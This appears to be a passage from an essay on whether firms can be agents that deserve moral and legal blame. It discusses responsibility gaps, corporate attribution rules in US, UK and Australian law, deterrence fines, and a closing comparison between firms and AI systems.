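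On Ludwig's account, "the lamp firm ordered glass" can be true without the firm having a mind. The firm may keep its suppliers for fifty years while everyone in it changes, because new people take over the same roles. The account fits single acts such as signing and dismissing especially well. Ludwig has more to explain when a firm keeps finding new ways to reach the same result and that result is not part of anyone's role. Even then, he can point to the roles whose holders made each adjustment.

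Hess, in *Re-bunking corporate agency*, defends corporate agency against two objections. One is that a corporate agent would have to be immaterial, since nobody can point to it apart from its people and property. Hess replies that it is a material thing made up of its members in an organised arrangement, even though it is spread over many places and depends on people choosing to take part.

The other charge is that realists count the same intentions twice, once as the members' and again as the company's. Hess thinks this confuses explaining how a company acts with proving that it doesn't act. Hess makes this complaint about Ludwig, whose analysis of members' behaviour may explain corporate behaviour without ruling it out. A company's attitudes may also differ from those of any member, much as an object made from parts in several shades of green can have an overall shade that none of the parts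 has.

Hess shows that we can't eliminate the firm just by describing its members. But Moen could accept this and still ask what mentioning the firm adds once we know what its members did and why.

### When other members would have done the same

Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, accept that social events result from what individuals think and do. But they argue that we need a higher-level explanation when a pattern would remain the same despite changes in the individual attitudes and actions that produce it. An account of the particular people involved would then be accurate, but would leave out that other people would have produced the same result.

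List and Pettit compare this with explaining a person's behaviour. Someone who wants coffee may walk to the kitchen each morning with slightly different neurons firing, and the desire explains the walk better than a list of neurons would. Moen objects that group members plot against one another in a way that neurons don't. In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen makes clear that this objection works only if groups, unlike individuals, consist of several agents.

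The difference matters when a result depends on who is plotting. Suppose A, who lied about the danger, leaves the company and an honest worker with the same opinions replaces him. The pay cut now passes. To explain why it failed before, we have to mention A's motives, and it would be misleading to say that the company thought the danger was slight. But if every plausible replacement would also have voted against the cut, A's motives would matter much less.

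Different decisions by the same firm may need different explanations. When the vet's clinics changed their drug supplier, the purchasing rules might have led almost any competent manager to the same choice, so it makes sense to say that the clinics were looking for a cheaper drug. If the vet later opens a clinic for donkeys because she is fond of them, and no other owner would have done so, her fondness is the better explanation. The evidence from changes of chief executive is too mixed to show how often real firms resemble either case.

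Surviving a change of members doesn't make something a goal, either. The price of wheat might stay the same if all the farmers and bakers were replaced but the harvest and demand were unchanged, yet the market isn't trying to reach that price.

Tarnside is different if it redesigns its ranking whenever the number of new accounts falls. Suppose it does, and a regulator wants it to stop. If it does so because one director loves growth and persuades the others, removing her may be enough. But if almost any directors would do the same given Tarnside's present reports and bonuses, the regulator could replace the whole board and the new one would still redesign the ranking until new accounts recovered.

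## What follows for moral and legal responsibility

If new directors would keep redesigning Tarnside's ranking as the old ones did, a regulator may fine the lender itself. Customers who paid for useless accounts may want to blame the lender too. But something can be an agent without being a fair target for blame. A fox that raids a henhouse has a goal and acts on what it sees and smells, yet nobody blames it morally, because it can't judge whether killing hens is wrong. A *moral agent* can judge whether an action is wrong and act on that judgement.

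### When a firm could deserve blame

List and Pettit hold that an agent is responsible for a choice if the options differ in some morally significant way, the agent has the understanding and evidence it needs to judge them, and it controls which one it takes. List (2019) uses a version of these conditions in *Group Responsibility* to discuss a disaster at sea.

In March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and almost 200 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see the doors from the bridge. Captains had asked the company for warning lights, but managers had refused. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but no individual's legal responsibility matched the scale of the harm.

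The ferry company had a significant choice, since it could have fitted the lights. Its captains had also given it the evidence. Whether it could judge that evidence morally depends on how it was organised. List thinks a company can make moral judgements if it has procedures for making them and acting on them. A safety committee with the power to keep a ship in port would be an example.

Control is harder to establish, because employees carry out everything a company does. List argues that an agent controls an action if the agent's own state makes the difference to whether the action happens. On this account, the ferry company controlled the refusal to buy the lights if its spending rules would have led almost any manager to refuse, but the manager controlled it if only he would have refused.

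On this account, a company could escape blame by never setting up a way to make moral judgements. List therefore proposes that governments license a powerful organisation for high-stakes work only if it can show that it meets the conditions for responsibility. If the ferry company didn't meet them, it should never have had permission to run ferries.

### A harm that every director opposed

Suppose a toy company's policy is to launch a chemistry set if the safety tests were thorough, the instructions are clear and the bottles are childproof. Each of its three directors doubts that a different one of these conditions is met, and so opposes the launch. As in the workers' vote on the pay cut, each condition passes by two votes to one, and the company launches the set. A bottle leaks and burns a child. If people are to blame only for decisions they supported, none of the directors is to blame.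 But a single owner who had heard all three doubts and launched the set anyway would plainly deserve blame. Philosophers call this shortfall in blame a *responsibility gap*.

List warns that a gap in individual responsibility doesn't by itself show that the company is responsible. When a hurricane does enormous damage and no person is to blame, it doesn't follow that the hurricane is. The gap is a reason to look for another responsible agent, but the company must still meet the conditions for responsibility.

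The toy company's gap may also be smaller than it looks. Because each question passed by a single vote, any director could have stopped the launch by changing one yes to a no. That would have meant lying about the question, but a director could instead have told the others that she opposed the launch and asked them to suspend the policy. If all three noticed that they all opposed the launch and still said nothing, they share the blame for the burn.

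On a larger board, a director may have no such power. If eleven directors vote and each question passes by eight to three, no single vote changes a result. List mentions a looser test, under which a vote contributes if it was a necessary part of some set of votes that would have been enough. Any six yes votes would have been enough, and each of the eight yes voters belongs to such a set of six, so all eight contributed to that answer. It's less clear that they deserve blame for answering one question honestly when they opposed what the company did with the answer.

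### Who wrote the rules?

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez argued in the 1980s that an agent is morally responsible only for what it brings about through its own intentions and bodily movements. A company has no body apart from its employees' bodies, and the employees have their own intentions, so he thought they were the ones responsible. David Rönnegard defended a similar conclusion in a 2015 book, arguing that companies can neither form intentions nor choose autonomously.

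A realist can reply that a company's policy sometimes makes more difference than the person carrying it out, as with the ferry company's spending rules. But somebody wrote those rules and other people left them in place, so critics of corporate responsibility can look among them for individuals to blame.

Collins develops this idea in *Duties of Group Agents and Group Members*, but still holds that groups have duties. She argues that whenever a group agent fails in its duty, at least one member has also failed in a duty, perhaps much earlier. Members' duties can go beyond their job descriptions. If a university ought to sell its shares in oil companies, for example, a lecturer there should use her position to press for the sale, even if nobody has asked her to. People who design a procedure should also guard against others' negligence and malice. Whoever wrote the toy company's launch policy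 could have required a final vote on the launch itself.

Collins accepts that founders can't prepare for everything. She also allows that a false but reasonable belief can excuse someone from blame for failing in a duty. A Starbucks executive might reasonably think that her colleagues will do nothing to raise coffee growers' pay, and so do nothing herself. If her colleagues all think the same, the growers stay poor and perhaps none of the executives deserves much blame. So even if every case involves some member failing in a duty, there can still be a shortfall of blame.

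### Does blaming the firm add anything?

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, grants that some groups can be moral agents but denies that a large corporation is one of them. His main case is Volkswagen, whose managers directed engineers to fit diesel cars with devices that made the cars look cleaner during emissions tests. If "Volkswagen" means its managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. If it means everyone who works there, it includes people who installed seats or served lunch and did not know the devices existed.

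Strudler compares such workers to the enslaved crew of a ship that pirates have captured. If the pirates turn the ship south while the crew scrub the deck, the pirates turned it, not everyone on board. Pettit would connect ordinary employees to a company through their commitment to its leaders' authority. Strudler replies that a Volkswagen electrician accepts orders about wiring in return for her wages, but has not promised to stand behind a fraud and has no reason to. He concludes that governments should stop prosecuting corporations.

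This is a strong argument against treating every employee as an accomplice, but blaming a company doesn't require that. List points out that a person's muscles contribute to what the person does without being responsible for it. In the same way, the electrician's work may help keep Volkswagen running without making her a party to the fraud. Strudler also allows that a group of managers could be a responsible agent, so he could blame the toy company's board as a group even if no director deserved much blame individually. This would close the gap without blaming the rest of the company.

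A firm and its members can each be fully to blame for the same wrong, just as two burglars can each be fully guilty of the same burglary. Blaming the firm therefore doesn't excuse the individuals in it, as some people worry it does. List holds that people remain responsible for what they knowingly and willingly did in carrying out a firm's action, authorising it or designing the organisation. Wells Fargo paid the penalties, and its board also cut executives' pay.

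The worry that holding a firm responsible lets its executives escape blame is more plausible when the case is settled. Executives who negotiate with prosecutors on the firm's behalf can offer shareholders' money, and prosecutors with too many cases may accept it instead of doing the slower work of proving what each executive knew. Prosecutors can reduce this risk by refusing to settle until the firm hands over evidence about individuals.

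### Five employees and one polluted river

Courts can't wait for philosophers to agree on whether firms have minds. Many crimes require knowledge or intention, so courts need an *attribution rule*, which decides whose acts and states of mind count as the firm's. Suppose it is a crime to knowingly release more than 100 kilograms of a listed chemical into a river in a month, and five employees of a paint maker each know one fact:

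- The buyer knows that a thinner with a harmless-sounding brand name is pure toluene.
- The chemist knows that toluene is on the list.
- The stock clerk knows that the plant rinses away 140 kilograms of the thinner every month.
- The machine operator knows that the rinse water runs into the river.
- The compliance officer knows that the limit is 100 kilograms.

Together these facts reveal a crime, but none of the five knows enough to see it.

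In American federal law, a company is usually guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. This is called *vicarious liability*, and it applies even if the employee is very junior. If the machine operator had known all five facts and kept rinsing to save the company money, the paint maker would be guilty. But no employee has the required knowledge, so under this rule the company doesn't have it either.

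Prosecutors could instead rely on the *collective-knowledge doctrine*, under which a company knows the sum of what its employees know. Lawyers generally trace it to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). According to LexPlug's summary, *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, a customer made 31 large cash withdrawals, each time using several cheques for less than $10,000 apiece, and the bank failed to report them as the law required. One employee knew about the withdrawals and others knew about the duty to report them. The trial judge told the jury to add up the employees' knowledge, and the appeals court upheld the conviction. It held that the jury could find a wilful violation from collective knowledge or from the organisation's flagrant indifference to its duties.

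Under this doctrine, the paint maker knew that it was exceeding the limit. But the doctrine appears only sporadically in later cases, as Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) notes. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to apply it to false claims for government money, because doing so would let prosecutors assemble "scraps of innocent knowledge", as Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) reports. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) describes a recent securities case in which the court required a single official to have the guilty state of mind. An American prosecutor therefore couldn't count on convicting the paint maker.

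A realist about group agents needn't accept the doctrine, even though it may sound like realism. On the functional definition, a belief has to be able to guide what the firm does. Nobody has combined the paint maker's five facts, so together they can't guide anything it does. If a computer system had combined them and the company had used the result to schedule its rinsing at night, it would be much more natural to say that the company knew.

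English law took a narrower approach. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the branch manager hadn't noticed that the cheaper packs had run out. The House of Lords held that the manager's failure wasn't Tesco's own. For most crimes that required a guilty state of mind, prosecutors had to prove that someone who was the company's *directing mind and will* had that state of mind. In practice this meant board members, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's briefing *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). None of the five employees qualifies, so the paint maker would not be guilty even if one of them had known everything.

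This rule favoured large companies, whose directors are furthest from the work. Prosecutors charged the ferry company with manslaughter, but in 1990 the judge ordered an acquittal because there was too little evidence against anyone senior enough to count as its directing mind. The same carelessness would have been easy to attribute to a small ferry business whose owner was also the captain. Parliament responded in 2007 by creating a special manslaughter offence based on how senior management organised a company's activities.

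A provision that came into force in December 2023 made a company guilty of an economic crime if a senior manager committed it while acting within his or her actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* replaced that provision on 29 June 2026 and extended the test to every criminal offence in the United Kingdom. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. This could include the head of a division or a regional manager.

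Unlike American vicarious liability, the new test doesn't require the manager to have meant to benefit the company, so a finance director who steals from her employer could, in theory, make it guilty of the fraud it suffered. The company also can't defend itself by showing that it had good procedures for preventing crime. But a senior manager must still commit an offence, and none did at the paint maker, so it remains not guilty. Slaughter and May noted in May 2026 that prosecutors had not yet brought a case under the 2023 version, so courts had not clarified its limits.

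Australia's federal Criminal Code comes closest to examining the organisation itself. A prosecutor can establish a company's intention, knowledge or recklessness by showing that it authorised or permitted the offence. One way is to prove that its *corporate culture* encouraged or tolerated breaking the law, or that it failed to maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and usual practices. If the paint maker's managers had discouraged departments from comparing figures because earlier comparisons had led to expensive repairs, the company could be guilty. If it had a sensible reporting system that missed the five facts through bad luck, it probably would not be.

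| Attribution rule | Where the prosecutor has to look | Is the paint maker guilty? |
|---|---|---|
| US vicarious liability | One employee, however junior, acting for the company | No |
| US collective knowledge | All employees' knowledge added together | Yes, if the court accepts the doctrine |
| English directing mind | A director or someone of similar standing | No |
| UK senior-manager test | A senior manager who commits the offence | No |
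| Australian corporate culture | The company's policies and practices | Only if they encouraged or tolerated the breach, or failed to require compliance |

The Australian rule fits the cases in this debate best, because it makes guilt depend on why nobody put the facts together. But corporate culture is hard to prove, and prosecutors have seldom relied on the rule. Crimes that don't require knowledge avoid this difficulty. If the law simply prohibited releasing too much toluene, the paint maker would be guilty whatever its employees knew.

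### Real organisations in company law

Micheler and Chim (2025), in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, argue that company law makes more sense if we accept that organisations are real. They are answering the law professor Stephen Bainbridge, who objects that only people act, not corporations. Micheler and Chim agree with him on that, but they call organisations real because routines and procedures persist when people leave, and lead people to do things they otherwise wouldn't. One of their examples is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the *Challenger* space shuttle, which broke apart after launch in 1986. Vaughan traced the disaster to a culture at NASA in which people had come to accept signs of danger as normal.

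Micheler and Chim think English law also treats a company as more than a collection of its participants. Directors owe their duties to the company rather than to its shareholders, and courts expect them to set up adequate systems of internal control. Companies are also liable for crimes and for civil wrongs such as negligence, and Micheler and Chim think this liability would otherwise be unnecessary.

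Susan Watson, another critic, points out that a company can exist on the register without ever having had an organisation. Micheler and Chim compare this to using a chair as a ladder, since the chair's shape still reflects the needs of someone sitting down. That answers Watson fairly well. But being real in the sense of affecting what people do is far from being a moral agent, since a traffic jam is real in that sense too. Their account gives lawmakers a good reason to regulate a firm's procedures, but it leaves open whether the firm deserves blame when those procedures fail.

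### Fining firms to change what they do

Economists can justify corporate liability without settling whether firms are agents. Suppose the paint maker could treat its rinse water for £300,000 a year, and the pollution does £500,000 of harm. If the regulator catches one polluter in four, a fine equal to the harm costs the company only £125,000 on average, so polluting is cheaper. The economist Gary Becker's work on crime in the 1960s suggests a fine of

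F = H/p,

where H is the harm and p is the chance of getting caught. Here that is £500,000 divided by 1/4, or £2 million. Polluting then costs £500,000 on average, and the company does better to treat the water. The company's directors only have to care about its money, and they usually know better than a court which procedures would prevent a breach.

A fine that ignores the company's efforts can also discourage it from looking for violations, as the law professor Jennifer Arlen pointed out in 1994. Suppose the paint maker has installed the treatment equipment, but there is a 10% chance each year that staff will bypass it. If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the expected fine is 0.1 × 0.25 × £2 million = £50,000. An internal audit would halve the chance of a breach but leave records that raise the chance of getting caught to 75%. The expected fine would then be 0.05 × 0.75 × £2 million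 = £75,000. The company is better off without the audit, unless the regulator reduces fines for firms that investigate and report themselves. If such firms pay half the usual fine, the expected fine with an audit falls to £37,500.

Fines also fall on shareholders, including those who bought their shares after the pollution ended. A manager who owns 1% of the paint maker loses only £20,000 when it pays a £2 million fine, so he may still pollute to earn a £50,000 bonus for saving on water treatment. If the whole company is worth only £1 million, it can't pay more than that, and limited liability protects the shareholders from paying the rest. Its expected loss is then £250,000, less than the £300,000 it would spend on treatment. Fines on firms therefore work better alongside penalties for the managers responsible.

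The incentive argument doesn't fully answer Strudler, who objects to criminal blame. A civil penalty of the same size could have much the same effect on the company's budget without declaring anyone guilty. A conviction may deter further by damaging the company's reputation or excluding it from government contracts, but this gives a reason to punish the company without showing that it deserves punishment.

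### Firms and AI systems

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that firms and AI systems raise similar problems because both can be goal-directed agents without being human. He suggests regarding a firm as an AI system whose hardware is people. If a self-driving car injures someone even though its makers, owner and regulators all took proper care, there may be a responsibility gap like the toy company's.

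List sees no reason in principle why an AI system couldn't meet the same conditions for responsibility as a firm. He thinks the system's responsibility is even harder to reduce to that of the people involved, because people make up a firm but only design and operate an AI system. He compares them to parents, who aren't normally responsible for what their adult children do.

List would allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system meets these conditions or its legal representatives take full responsibility for it. Money or insurance would have to be available for fines and compensation. Where a system can't be a responsible agent, he suggests *strict liability*, under which owners or operators pay for any harm even if they did nothing wrong. This would encourage them to make the system as safe as they could.

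A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, rejects both parts of List's condition. Requiring moral agency could keep a medical system off the market even if it diagnosed patients more accurately than doctors and regulators could withdraw it when it went wrong. The reply also calls moral AI largely theoretical, but that is less convincing now that AI models routinely refuse tasks on ethical grounds. Still, refusing isn't enough to establish responsibility. A regulator who tested only single copies of a model could also miss problems that appear when copies work together, as they did in Shen and colleagues' consultancy.

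The reply's objection to transferring responsibility is stronger. The gap exists because the people involved aren't fully responsible, so making one of them fully liable seems unfair. In a firm, some people have at least accepted positions that carry legal responsibility. According to the reply, an AI system has no equally obvious candidate. If the developer's company accepts liability as a condition of a licence, that is ordinary corporate liability. The reply instead suggests no-fault insurance for medical AI, which would compensate injured patients without blaming anyone.

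Insurance of this kind would help patients, but it might do little to prevent injuries if every developer paid the same premium. Charging more to developers whose systems cause more harm would restore some of their incentive to make those systems safer. List's proposal for strict liability is easier to defend as a way to help patients and prevent injuries than as a way to assign blame, because a developer can be the right party to pay for an accident without being morally responsible for it.
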